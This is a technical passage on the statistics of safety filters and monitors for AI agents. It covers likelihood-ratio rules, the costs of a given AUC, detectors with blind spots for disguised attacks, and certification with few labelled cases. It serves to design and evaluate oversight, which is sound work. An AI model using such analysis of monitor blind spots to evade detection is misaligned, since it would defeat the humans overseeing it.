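| Rating | Unsafe cases | Safe cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The likelihood ratio of a rating is its frequency among unsafe cases divided by its frequency among safe ones. Blocking every case rated 4 stops 50 unsafe cases and 10 safe ones, or 0.2 safe cases for each unsafe one. That figure is 0.67 for rating 3, 2.0 for rating 1 and 5.0 for rating 2. An operator who wants to catch 90 unsafe cases should therefore block ratings 4, 3 and 1, which also blocks 50 safe cases. A plain threshold has to take the ratings in numerical order, so it catches 90 unsafe cases by blocking ratings 4, 3 and 2, which also blocks 80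 safe cases.

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result that, among all rules with the same miss rate, the rule that blocks cases in descending order of likelihood ratio has the lowest false-block rate. The rule may have to choose at random among cases at the boundary. To catch 95 unsafe cases in the example, the operator also blocks a random half of the cases rated 2, which brings the number of blocked safe cases to 75. Any other rule that catches as many unsafe cases must replace some cases with others that have a lower likelihood ratio, and so block more safe cases for each unsafe one caught.

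Ray writes this lowest false-block rate as roc(β), where β is the permitted miss rate. The function is convex, so catching each further unsafe case means blocking at least as many additional safe cases as catching the one before it. A strict limit on the miss rate requires the last few percentage points of detection, which add the most false blocks.

The function depends on the information that reaches the filter, so further processing of the same score cannot lower it. Operators often respond to a disappointing detector by recalibrating it, which means rescaling the scores so that, for instance, about 70 per cent of the cases scored 0.7 are unsafe. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing rescaling leaves the detection rate and the false-block rate unchanged at every corresponding threshold. Changing the order of the scores, however, can reduce false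 blocks. In the example, swapping ratings 1 and 2 cuts the number of blocked safe cases from 80 to 50 without any new information from the detector. The operator needs labelled data to find such a swap, and those data must be separate from the calibration set.

New information can lower the function, but Ray notes that it may not lower it at the miss rate the operator cares about. The theorem also assumes that the filter's decisions don't change which cases arrive. If an agent reacts to a block by trying something else, the ROC curve may not show how much is lost by using a weaker score.

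### The price in terms of the AUC

Operators often know only a detector's AUC, the chance that a random unsafe case outscores a random safe one. Converting the AUC to a false-block rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. In the simplest model, safe scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores follow the same distribution shifted up by a distance d. The likelihood ratio then rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is the best rule.

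The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is normal with mean d and variance 2. It is positive with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is the AUC, so

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

To miss a share m of unsafe cases, the operator sets the threshold at d − z, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − m), or 1.645 for a 5 per cent miss rate. A safe case reaches that threshold with probability

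false-block rate = Φ(z − d).

With an AUC of 0.80, d is 1.19 and the threshold is −0.45. That is below the average safe score, so the filter blocks well over half of the safe cases.

| AUC | Distance d | False-block rate at a 10% miss rate | At a 5% miss rate | At a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 71% | 82% | 94% |
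| 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 2% | 5% | 17% |

At a 5 per cent miss rate, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.88 before the filter lets through half of the safe cases.

The same gain in AUC lowers the false-block rate much more for a strong detector than for a weak one. At a 5 per cent miss rate, going from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers it by 3.7 percentage points, from 90.1 to 86.4 per cent, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it by 18.6 points, from 43.3 to 24.8 per cent. The weak detector's improvement removes one in 25 complaints from wrongly blocked users, and the strong detector's removes more than two in five. However, the share of safe traffic that gets through grows by about a third in both cases, from 9.9 to 13.6 per cent for the weak detector and from 56.7 to 75.2 per cent for the strong one. If the alternative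 to the filter is switching the system off, counting the safe cases that get through seems fairer, and improving a weak detector is then more worthwhile than the table suggests.

A stricter limit on the miss rate also makes the filter block more safe cases. With an AUC of 0.80, tightening the limit from 5 to 1 per cent cuts the share of safe cases allowed from 32 to 13 per cent. An agent that may take five unsafe actions in a row needs this stricter limit, because a miss rate of 5 per cent per episode requires about 1 per cent per action. The margin for sampling error has a similar but smaller effect. In the example with 199 labelled unsafe cases, the exact binomial bound led to an average true miss rate of 3 per cent for a target of 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the filter allows 24 per cent of safe cases instead of 32.

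Ray's example of a useful target is a miss rate of at most 5 per cent with a false-block rate of at most 10 per cent. Under the model, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to meet these limits, and about 0.995 to meet them over a five-step episode in which every action is unsafe. The best of Ray's 23 judges had an AUC of 0.858. Under the model, a judge with that AUC would block 55 per cent of safe cases at a 5 per cent miss rate.

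A second detector can close part of that gap. Suppose two detectors each have an AUC of 0.80, and their errors are independent within both the safe and the unsafe cases. The best rule adds the two scores and sets a threshold on the sum. The distance d grows by a factor of √2, the AUC rises to 0.88 and the false-block rate at a 5 per cent miss rate drops from 68 to 48 per cent. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the false-block rate drops only to 61 per cent. Two language model judges that score the same text and were trained on similar data may well be more correlated than that.

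### Detectors with the same AUC and different prices

The table depends on the assumption that safe and unsafe scores are equally spread out. Unsafe scores may well vary more, because blatant attacks can score very high while well-disguised ones score like ordinary traffic. If unsafe scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and safe scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the AUC is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), a formula that *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives for experiments on human perception. The threshold for a 5 per cent miss rate is μ − 1.645σ.

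All three detectors below have an AUC of 0.80.

| Standard deviation of unsafe scores | Mean of unsafe scores | False-block rate at a 5% miss rate | At a 50% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 45% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 68% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.88 | 92% | 3% |

At a 5 per cent miss rate, the false-block rate doubles from the top row to the bottom one. The order reverses at a 50 per cent miss rate, where the detector with the widest spread has by far the lowest false-block rate. This detector picks out blatant cases well, which is enough for a lenient filter, but it is bad at picking out the disguised ones that a strict filter must also catch. Below a 3 per cent miss rate, it does worse than a random score. At a 1 per cent miss rate, it lets through only 0.3 per cent of safe cases, while a random score would let through 1 per cent.

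With a standard deviation of 2, a plain threshold is no longer the best rule. Unsafe scores are more common than safe ones at both ends of the scale, so a very low score is also a warning sign. The likelihood-ratio rule for a 5 per cent miss rate allows only scores between about −0.90 and −0.35 and blocks 82 per cent of safe cases, compared with 92 per cent for the plain threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it improves on the threshold by less than one percentage point. The operator would have to establish from data whether very low scores are a warning sign for a real detector, and unsafe cases with such scores are rare in most samples.

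Normal distributions are not needed to make the point. Here are two other detectors with an AUC of 0.80:

- One gives only two scores, high and low. It scores 95 per cent of unsafe cases and 35 per cent of safe cases high. Blocking the high scores gives a 5 per cent miss rate and a 35 per cent false-block rate.
- The other recognises 60 per cent of unsafe cases with certainty and gives the remaining 40 per cent the same random scores as safe cases. To keep the miss rate at 5 per cent, the filter has to block seven eighths of that unrecognised group. It therefore blocks seven eighths of safe cases, or 87.5 per cent.

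If the ROC curve never gets steeper from left to right, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 and a 5 per cent miss rate can have a false-block rate anywhere from 35 to 87.5 per cent.

Measurements on real detectors show the same gap between ranking and filtering. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports an activation monitor with an AUC of 0.957 that detects only 64 per cent of unsafe cases under a false-block limit of 5 per cent. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast-cancer screening, compared five models on one dataset and found that the one with the lowest AUC could safely dismiss the most cases. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* accepts the AUC as a way to screen candidate tests, but argues that a test's usefulness depends on the cutoff and the error rates at that cutoff.

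This is why Ray advises setting the target as an operating point rather than an AUC. The advice seems right, and it also applies to comparing detectors. AUC partly reflects performance at miss rates the filter will never use, so the false-block rate at the intended miss rate is a better basis for choosing a detector. However, this false-block rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the few unsafe cases with the lowest scores.

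### The price of protecting the hardest cases

A separate limit for one type of unsafe case, which keeps the filter from missing that type far more often than the others, has a price of its own. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, calculate this price for software that checks video during gallbladder surgery. Before the surgeon applies the first clip, the software either confirms that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough or asks for another look. Confirming corresponds to allowing a case, and a video with insufficient exposure is the unsafe case. (The paper's scores rise with sufficiency, so the direction is reversed here.)

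Three experts rate each video and the majority decides. Of the 495 insufficient videos in the training data, 135 were disputed, meaning one expert had judged the exposure sufficient. These videos resemble sufficient ones, and a detector tends to give them low scores.

The paper limits the share of safe cases a filter can allow by applying the Neyman–Pearson result to the disputed cases alone. If a filter may miss at most a share α of disputed cases, then the share of safe cases it allows cannot exceed the power, at level α, of the best test for telling safe cases from disputed ones. The clear-cut unsafe cases do not affect this bound. For a filter with a plain threshold, the operator can draw the ROC curve for safe cases against disputed cases only and read from it the share of safe cases the filter allows at α.

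A weak detector can block many more safe cases than the ordinary ROC curve suggests. Xiang and colleagues' main detector has an AUC of just 0.69 when separating safe videos from disputed ones. In the equal-spread model, a detector with that AUC must block 72 per cent of safe cases to keep the miss rate at 10 per cent. A detector with an AUC of 0.84, roughly what the paper's detectors achieve on all insufficient videos together, would block 45 per cent.

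A better detector helps only up to a point, because the labels are uncertain. The paper treats each panel as a random draw of three from a pool of 20 experts and considers an ideal detector that is given the number of the 20 who would call the video sufficient. Even this detector cannot predict which three will sit on the panel. In the model that the paper fits to the training votes, the ideal detector separates safe from disputed videos with an AUC of 0.87. If it may miss at most 10 per cent of disputed videos, it allows at most 68 per cent of the sufficient ones and so blocks at least 32 per cent. The 68 per cent ceiling is very uncertain, because three votes per video reveal little about what the whole pool would think. It ranges from 51 to 95 per cent over all distributions of expert opinion that reproduce the observed votes.

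If disputed cases have no limit of their own, a detector can also miss many of them while keeping the overall miss rate low, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for disputed and clear-cut cases. If 27 per cent of unsafe cases are disputed and the overall miss rate is 10 per cent, a detector that misses 6 per cent of clear-cut cases misses about 21 per cent of disputed ones. If it misses 3 per cent of clear-cut cases and the overall rate is still 10 per cent, it misses about 29 per cent of disputed ones.

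Xiang and colleagues prove that this is the expected direction of change. In their panel model, if the overall miss rate is held fixed, the miss rate on disputed cases, the hardest group, never falls as the detector becomes less noisy. This is because the threshold rises as the detector improves, until the overall miss rate is back at its limit, and the unsafe cases that score below it are increasingly those that many experts would also pass. If the operator instead certifies a limit on the miss rate for disputed cases, the same improvement lets more safe cases through without adding disputed misses.

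The proof assumes that the detectors are noisier or cleaner versions of one another and that panels are drawn at random. The dataset's documentation does not describe its panels as random. The bound on what must be given up for protection needs neither assumption. It applies to any group of unsafe cases that labellers can identify in the calibration data, such as one type of attack, even if the filter cannot recognise the group in deployment.

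### How prevalence changes the price

When the limit is on the miss rate, the number of safe cases blocked for each unsafe case caught depends on how common unsafe cases are, although the false-block rate does not. In the equal-spread model, with an AUC of 0.80 and a 5 per cent miss rate, the filter blocks about 6 safe cases for each unsafe case caught if 10 per cent of cases are unsafe, and about 70 if 1 per cent are.

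Pollanen calculates the likelihood ratio needed for at least half of flags to be correct, for the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. This ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-block rate. It must be at least (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is 9 at a prevalence of 10 per cent, 19 at 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. Pollanen puts the ratio for existing tools at 2 to 6. A filter that has to catch nearly everything needs a low threshold, which makes its ratio even lower. In the model with an AUC of 0.80 and a 5 per cent miss rate, the ratio is 0.95/0.675, or 1.4.

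Pollanen also gives rough figures for an AUC of 0.70. About 70 per cent of flags are correct when prevalence is 50 per cent, 25 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 10 per cent when it is 3 per cent. These figures imply likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6, so they do not describe one fixed threshold. All three ratios suit a tool that is allowed many misses. At a 5 per cent miss rate, the equal-spread model with the same AUC gives a ratio of only 1.16. At a prevalence of 3 per cent, 3.5 per cent of the filter's blocks would then be correct, compared with 3 per cent if it blocked at random. The guarantee on the miss rate would be just as sound, but almost all the blocked cases that staff reviewed would be false alarms.

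Prevalence matters more directly for joint risk. Because joint risk is prevalence times miss rate, a limit of α permits a miss rate of α/prevalence. Selective risk leads to a condition like Pollanen's but for the allowed cases:

(share of safe cases allowed) ÷ (miss rate) ≥ [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − α) ÷ α].

This condition is easier to meet when unsafe cases are rare, whereas Pollanen's is harder. With a limit of 1 per cent, the filter must allow safe cases at at least 11 times the rate of unsafe ones if the prevalence is 10 per cent, and at least 99 times the rate if it is 50 per cent. The next table shows the consequences for the equal-spread model with an AUC of 0.80.

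| Prevalence | Miss rate permitted by a joint-risk limit of 1% | False-block rate for that limit | False-block rate for a selective-risk limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 12% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 68% | 96% |
| 50% | 2% | 81% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. If a developer reports that a filter meets a 1 per cent joint-risk limit and blocks only 12 per cent of safe cases, readers can tell little about the detector unless they also know the prevalence. A filter may also look worse in testing than in use, because test sets often contain a far larger share of unsafe cases than real traffic does. To meet the same limit, a filter that has to block too many safe cases on a balanced test set may have to block only a few in use.

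The selective-risk column relies on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the lowest scores belong almost entirely to safe cases. Real detectors may have no such region. The detector that recognises 60 per cent of unsafe cases and scores the rest like safe ones also has an AUC of 0.80. Once the filter blocks everything the detector recognises, lowering the threshold further blocks the remaining 40 per cent of unsafe cases at the same rate as the safe ones. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, the filter's selective risk therefore never falls below 4.3 per cent unless it blocks everything. The two-score detector, which has the same AUC, reaches 0.8 per cent.

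Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, identify the property that decides whether blocking lowers selective risk at all. They study a language model that works through a problem several times, takes a weighted vote on the answer and declines to answer if the vote is too close. A wrong answer is the unsafe case, and giving the answer corresponds to allowing it. Their separability gap at a threshold is the share of safe cases allowed minus the share of unsafe cases allowed, which is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. In the terms used here, their formula becomes

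prevalence − selective risk = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × gap ÷ coverage.

In the running example of 1,000 cases, the filter allows 50 per cent of safe cases and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, so the gap is 0.4. With a prevalence of 10 per cent and a coverage of 46 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.078. Selective risk is therefore 2.2 per cent, which is 7.8 percentage points below the prevalence.

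By the same formula, selective risk equals the prevalence when the gap is zero and exceeds it when the gap is negative. A chance-level score has a gap of zero at every threshold, so only block-all can meet a limit below the prevalence. A detector with an AUC above 0.5 can still have a zero or negative gap at some thresholds. The detector with widely spread unsafe scores has a negative gap at miss rates below 3 per cent, so if an operator tightens its threshold that far, the allowed cases will contain a higher proportion of unsafe cases than unfiltered traffic does.

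A positive gap also does not guarantee that a stricter threshold lowers selective risk. Gu and colleagues need a local condition for that: tightening the threshold slightly must remove a larger fraction of the remaining unsafe cases than of the remaining safe ones. The equal-spread model meets this condition at every threshold, but the detector with the blind spot stops meeting it once it has blocked every case it recognises.

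For joint risk, the gap determines how much traffic a given limit leaves:

coverage = joint risk ÷ prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × gap.

At a joint risk of 1 per cent and a prevalence of 10 per cent, a useless score gives a coverage of 10 per cent. The filter in the example has a gap of 0.4, which adds 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 points, and brings coverage to 46 per cent. Each extra 0.1 of gap adds another 9 points.

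The operator can estimate every quantity in these formulas from labelled data and use them to predict coverage and selective risk at any threshold before deployment. Gu and colleagues prove that their predictor of accuracy on the answered cases converges to the true value as the number of labels grows, over ranges of thresholds where the gap is bounded away from zero. The prediction is a planning estimate and does not include a margin for error. It is least reliable at strict thresholds, where the operator most needs it, because few labelled unsafe cases remain among those allowed.

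## Simulations with known risk and the number of labels a certificate needs

The formulas for coverage and selective risk assume the ROC curve is known. An operator instead has a few hundred labelled cases, and a certificate built from them has some chance of being wrong. Real data rarely show how often such certificates are wrong, because nobody knows the true risk of the chosen threshold. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10 per cent, the true selective risk is 12 per cent and the filter allows 60 test cases. In about 41 per cent of such tests, at most 6 of the 60 are unsafe, so the filter appears to meet its limit.

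In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distributions of safe and unsafe scores, so they can calculate the true risk at every threshold. They can then draw thousands of calibration sets and count how often a procedure picks a threshold whose true risk exceeds the limit. These counts apply to a real detector only to the extent that its scores resemble the simulated ones.

### The fewest labels that can certify anything

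Even with a perfect detector, certifying a filter requires a minimum number of labels. This minimum is the number needed when the filter allows no unsafe cases in calibration, which is the best possible result.

Conformal risk control with losses of 0 or 1 adds an allowance of 1/(n + 1) for the next case, even when the filter makes no errors on the n labelled cases. If this allowance exceeds the risk limit α, the rule returns block-all. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) includes this case in its formula for deciding which answers a reasoning model may submit. Its limit of 6.5 per cent applies to joint risk, so n counts all labelled problems, and at least 15 are needed. For the miss rate, n counts only unsafe cases, and a limit of 5 per cent requires at least 19. Ray calibrated 23 judges on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 of the 35 planted attacks for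 calibration, and at a 5 per cent limit every judge's filter blocked everything.

If 1 per cent of traffic is unsafe, a random sample needs about 1,900 cases to contain 19 unsafe ones, so the operator may need to collect unsafe cases separately. With 19 unsafe cases, which is the bare minimum, the true miss rate averages 5 per cent across calibration sets but exceeds 10 per cent for about one set in seven.

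The Clopper–Pearson certificate for selective risk needs more. If the true selective risk is α, the chance that a allowed cases include no unsafe one is (1 − α)ᵃ. An operator who tests G candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction needs this chance to be at most δ/G, which gives

a ≥ log(G/δ) ÷ (−log(1 − α)).

Balaji calls this the certification floor. At α = δ = 10 per cent, the floor is 22 allowed cases for a single threshold and 51 for 20 candidate thresholds. The same formula applies to the binomial bound on the miss rate, with G = 1 and unsafe cases in place of allowed ones. The next table uses δ = 10 per cent wherever δ applies.

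| Risk level α | Conformal risk control | Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | Clopper–Pearson, 20 thresholds | Hoeffding, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 24 | 29 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 51 | 116 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 104 | 461 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 528 | 11,513 |

For selective risk, the 51 labels must come from allowed cases, so a filter that allows 30 per cent of traffic needs about 170 labels in total. The 51 cases must also all be safe, which is unlikely with a weak score. One example uses the equal-spread model with an AUC of 0.80, a prevalence of 10 per cent, 200 labels and a risk limit of α = 5 per cent. A threshold that allows 104 of the labelled cases has a true selective risk of 2.9 per cent, which is well within the limit, but all 104 cases are safe in only about 5 per cent of calibration sets.

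Each unsafe case among the allowed ones raises the number of labels a certificate needs. At α = 10 per cent with 20 candidate thresholds, Balaji finds that a certificate needs about 195 allowed cases if 5 per cent of them are unsafe. With a single threshold, about 100 are enough, since *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives an upper limit of 9.1 per cent for 5 unsafe cases in 100, which is below α.

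These counts assume independent cases. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied a language model that reads fields such as prices from receipts and forms, where errors cluster within documents. The clustering increased the variance by a factor of 1.84 to 2.45, so 100 labelled fields carried about as much information as 40 to 55 independent ones. Gurram also found that scores with many ties can make a certificate impossible, no matter how many labels are available. When one input to the score failed, the number of distinct values fell from 1,702 to 257. The strictest available threshold then allowed 245 fields at once, and 11.4 per cent of them were wrong, which exceeded the 10 per cent limit. Language model judges that rate cases on a short scale could have the same problem.

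### How often an issued certificate is wrong

A guarantee with failure probability δ covers all calibration sets, including those for which the procedure returns block-all. Block-all cannot break the limit, so every failure happens when the procedure issues some other threshold. Balaji calls the chance of this the firing probability. Since failures make up at most a share δ of all calibration sets,

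P(certificate wrong | certificate issued) ≤ δ ÷ firing probability.

If δ is 10 per cent and the procedure issues a certificate in 20 per cent of draws, up to half of those certificates may be wrong. If it does so in 10 per cent of draws or fewer, all of them may be wrong. Balaji shows that this can happen with a procedure that ignores the data and, with probability at most δ, allows everything, but otherwise blocks everything. If the prevalence is above α, this procedure satisfies the guarantee even though every certificate it issues is wrong.

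Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a different method. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the data used to design the filter, but they warn that it does not give the same confidence in a design that has passed. Averaged over all designs, including the bad ones, selective risk is at most α + (1 − α)δ/coverage. With α = 5 per cent and δ = 10 per cent, the bound is 15.6 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 52.5 per cent at 20 per cent coverage.

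This problem is specific to selective risk. For the miss rate, the operator can always set the threshold at the lowest unsafe score, where the filter misses nothing in the calibration set. Whether a certificate exists then depends only on the number of unsafe labels, so the guarantee still holds when only issued certificates are counted. The same is true of Chen and Li's rule for joint risk, which depends only on n and α. For selective risk, the procedure issues a certificate when few enough of the allowed cases are unsafe, which can happen by luck.

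Balaji measured the effect with the equal-spread model on 20,000 simulated calibration sets per setting. The procedure tested up to 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction at δ = 10 per cent. The risk levels were three quarters and one half of the prevalence.

| Prevalence | AUC | Labels | Risk level α | Firing probability | Issued certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
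| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 12% | 2% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 2% | 15% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 4.5% | 0.01% | both of 2 |

The procedure broke its limit in at most 0.3 per cent of all draws, far less than the permitted 10 per cent. In the sixth setting, however, 69 per cent of the certificates it issued were wrong.

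In the model for the fourth setting, thresholds that meet the 8 per cent limit allow at most about 49 per cent of cases, or 75 of the 154 labelled ones. A certificate needs at least 64 allowed cases, so only a narrow range of thresholds can both meet the limit and be certified. Even in that range, the true risk is above 7 per cent, and a run of 64 allowed cases without an unsafe one occurs less than once in 100 draws. Thresholds just outside the range produce similar runs by chance almost as often.

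Most of the wrong certificates missed the risk limit by a small amount. In the first seven settings, the median excess ranged from 4 to 12 per cent of the limit, and the 90th percentile from 13 to 28 per cent. In the sixth setting, for example, the limit was 11 per cent, and half of the wrong certificates had a true risk below about 12.2 per cent. The last setting had two wrong certificates, with true risks of 1.54 and 1.63 times the limit. So where wrong certificates are common, they come from filters that are slightly too lenient, at least when the scores follow this model. A detector with a blind spot could behave differently.

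### Starting the tests at the floor

The Bonferroni correction accounts for much of the low firing probability. Fixed-sequence testing avoids it, but the usual order starts with the strictest threshold. If that threshold allows nine calibration cases, it cannot pass at any α below 23 per cent. Balaji's FS-floor starts further up:

1. Before calibration, the operator takes 50 candidate thresholds from the training data, which allow 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100 per cent of training cases. The scores for this step come from detectors trained without the case in question, because a detector scores its own training cases too well.
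2. The operator calculates the certification floor for a single threshold and multiplies it by a constant c, which can be 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4. The first threshold expected to allow that many calibration cases is the starting point.
3. To choose c, the operator simulates the equal-spread model with the AUC and prevalence seen in training and the planned number of labels, and takes the value with the highest coverage.
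4. The operator then runs the fixed-sequence test upwards from the starting threshold, using the exact binomial test, and keeps the last threshold to pass. If the first test fails, the filter blocks everything.

In the first setting of the table, the floor is 19 and the simulation selects c = 4. Testing therefore starts at the threshold that allows half of the cases, about 77 of the 154 labels. The first test passes with at most five unsafe cases among them, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds would lower that limit to two. The model predicts an average of about three unsafe cases, so the first test usually passes. With c = 1, testing would start with about 19 allowed cases, and the first test would pass only if none were unsafe.

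The usual proof for fixed-sequence testing applies, because the candidates, their order and the starting point are fixed before anyone sees a calibration label. If real scores do not follow the equal-spread model, the operator may choose a poor c and lose coverage, but the failure probability stays at or below δ.

| AUC | Risk level α | Coverage with Bonferroni | Coverage with FS-floor | FS-floor firing probability | Issued FS-floor certificates that are wrong |
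|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 12% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 6% |
| 0.82 | 8% | 5% | 27% | 49% | 8% |
| 0.71 | 12% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 8% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.76 | 16.5% | 6% | 26% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.66 | 6.8% | 1% | 8% | 14% | 16% |

Coverage is an average over all draws, with block-all counted as zero. FS-floor at least doubles the coverage of the Bonferroni procedure in every setting, and it also covered more on all of Balaji's real reasoning traces. But it breaks the limit more often, in 2 to 5 per cent of all draws in these settings (last column), compared with at most 0.3 per cent under Bonferroni. In five of the six settings, an issued certificate is more likely to be wrong under FS-floor than under Bonferroni. In the fourth setting, where Bonferroni almost never fired, that chance falls from 52 to 18 per cent. Firing more often does tighten the bound on that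 chance, δ/(firing probability), as Balaji argues, but the Bonferroni procedure was usually far below its bound.

An operator who cares mainly about the share of issued certificates that are wrong can lower δ. If the simulation predicts a firing probability of 40 per cent, δ = 2 per cent would keep that share at or below 5 per cent. But a lower δ raises the floor and makes the procedure fire less often, so the operator has to repeat the simulation at the new value.

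No proof supports choosing the starting point from the calibration data. Balaji also simulated a procedure that does this by starting at the first threshold that happens to pass. It exceeded the risk limit in at most 8 per cent of draws in every setting, but in the hardest setting 88 per cent of the certificates it issued were wrong.

### Label budgets for stronger and weaker scores

Balaji then varied the number of labels, keeping the prevalence at 16 per cent, α at 12 per cent and c at 2, with 2,000 draws for each point. With an AUC of 0.76, FS-floor fires in most draws once there are about 200 labels and covers half of the cases once there are about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, it certifies fewer than half even with 3,000 labels. FS-floor's advantage over Bonferroni is largest below a few hundred labels.

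More labels can raise coverage only up to a limit set by the detector score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) splits the share of cases that a filter must block into the part it would have to block even with a perfect ranking and the part due to imperfect ranking. (Losses that are not simply 0 or 1 can add a third part.) In Balaji's setting, a perfect detector has to block 4.5 per cent of cases. Under the equal-spread model, imperfect ranking adds 7.6 percentage points for an AUC of 0.76 and 23.8 points for an AUC of 0.66. With unlimited labels, the filters would therefore cover about 88 and 72 per cent of cases.

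So with 500 labels, the stronger detector blocks about 50 per cent of cases. About 38 percentage points of this come from having too few labels, five times as much as comes from the detector's imperfect ranking. An operator in this position would gain more from more labels than from a slightly better detector, although a better detector also reduces the number of labels needed.

The weaker detector improves slowly because its selective risk stays close to the limit. The threshold that allows half of the cases has a true risk of 9.9 per cent, about two points below α. The testing order may also slow the improvement. With c fixed at 2 and 3,000 labels, FS-floor starts at the threshold that allows 2 per cent of cases, and one unlucky result at or soon after that threshold ends the sequence. In the model, a single test of the threshold that allows half of the cases would pass nearly nine times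 in ten. With plenty of labels, the operator should probably start much further above the floor.

The forecast needs only an AUC and a prevalence from training, so the operator can run it before paying for any calibration labels. On Balaji's real data, it was off from the actual firing probability by about 10 percentage points on average, which is good enough to rule out hopeless projects.

The label budget must also cover training the detector. Gurram tested a flexible scoring model whose training and threshold used the same labels. With the error rate among accepted fields limited to 10 per cent, coverage was 41.6 per cent, but the error rate was 12.7 per cent and exceeded the limit in 95 per cent of random splits of the data. Using half of the labels for training and the other half for the threshold reduced the error rate to 9.2 per cent and coverage to 26.6 per cent. The effect was much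 smaller for a scoring model with only five parameters, so the problem is easy to overlook with simple detectors.

### Skipping the certificate, and choosing a bound

Given these requirements, an operator might instead use the naive rule, which sets the threshold by the observed risk alone. Zhou and Wang simulated this rule alongside three certified ones. Unsafe scores averaged 1.5 standard deviations above safe ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. They ran 100 trials per setting, each with 200 labels, and measured the resulting selective risk on 5,000 further cases. The certified rules applied a Bonferroni correction for all 200 possible thresholds at δ = 10 per cent. The table omits two settings in which the limit was no lower than the prevalence.

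| Prevalence | Risk level α | Naive coverage | Naive trials over the limit | Hoeffding coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage | Betting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 49% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 59% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 59% | 0% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
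| 50% | 20% | 45% | 54% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |

With the limit set at 5 per cent, the naive rule exceeded it in 49 to 73 per cent of trials. A rule that aims exactly at the limit should exceed it about half the time, and searching for the highest threshold favours thresholds that look good by luck. The figures count any excess, however small, and the measured risk has some sampling error, so they do not show that the naive rule lets through much more harm than intended.

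The certified rules never went over the limit in 2,700 synthetic runs, but in many of those runs they blocked everything and so could not have failed. In the model for the first row, a threshold that allows 86 per cent of cases would meet the 5 per cent limit, yet the best certified rule allows 0.8 per cent on average. To certify anything, that rule needs 149 allowed cases with none unsafe. If the operator fixed one threshold in advance to allow 60 per cent of cases, the Clopper–Pearson test would pass in about half of the draws. Reducing the number of tests helps far more here than changing the bound. Gurram found the same effect on receipts, where a fine grid of thresholds certified 0.09 per cent of fields and a grid of 15 certified 0.55 per cent.

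The bounds differ in tightness, however. With 200 cases, a true rate of 10 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, Zhou and Wang obtained average upper limits of 18.7 per cent from Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6 per cent from the betting bound and 14.3 per cent from Clopper–Pearson. With their correction for 200 thresholds, certification at α = 10 per cent requires at least about 380 allowed cases for Hoeffding and 73 for Clopper–Pearson, so 200 labels are too few for Hoeffding to certify that level even for a perfect detector.

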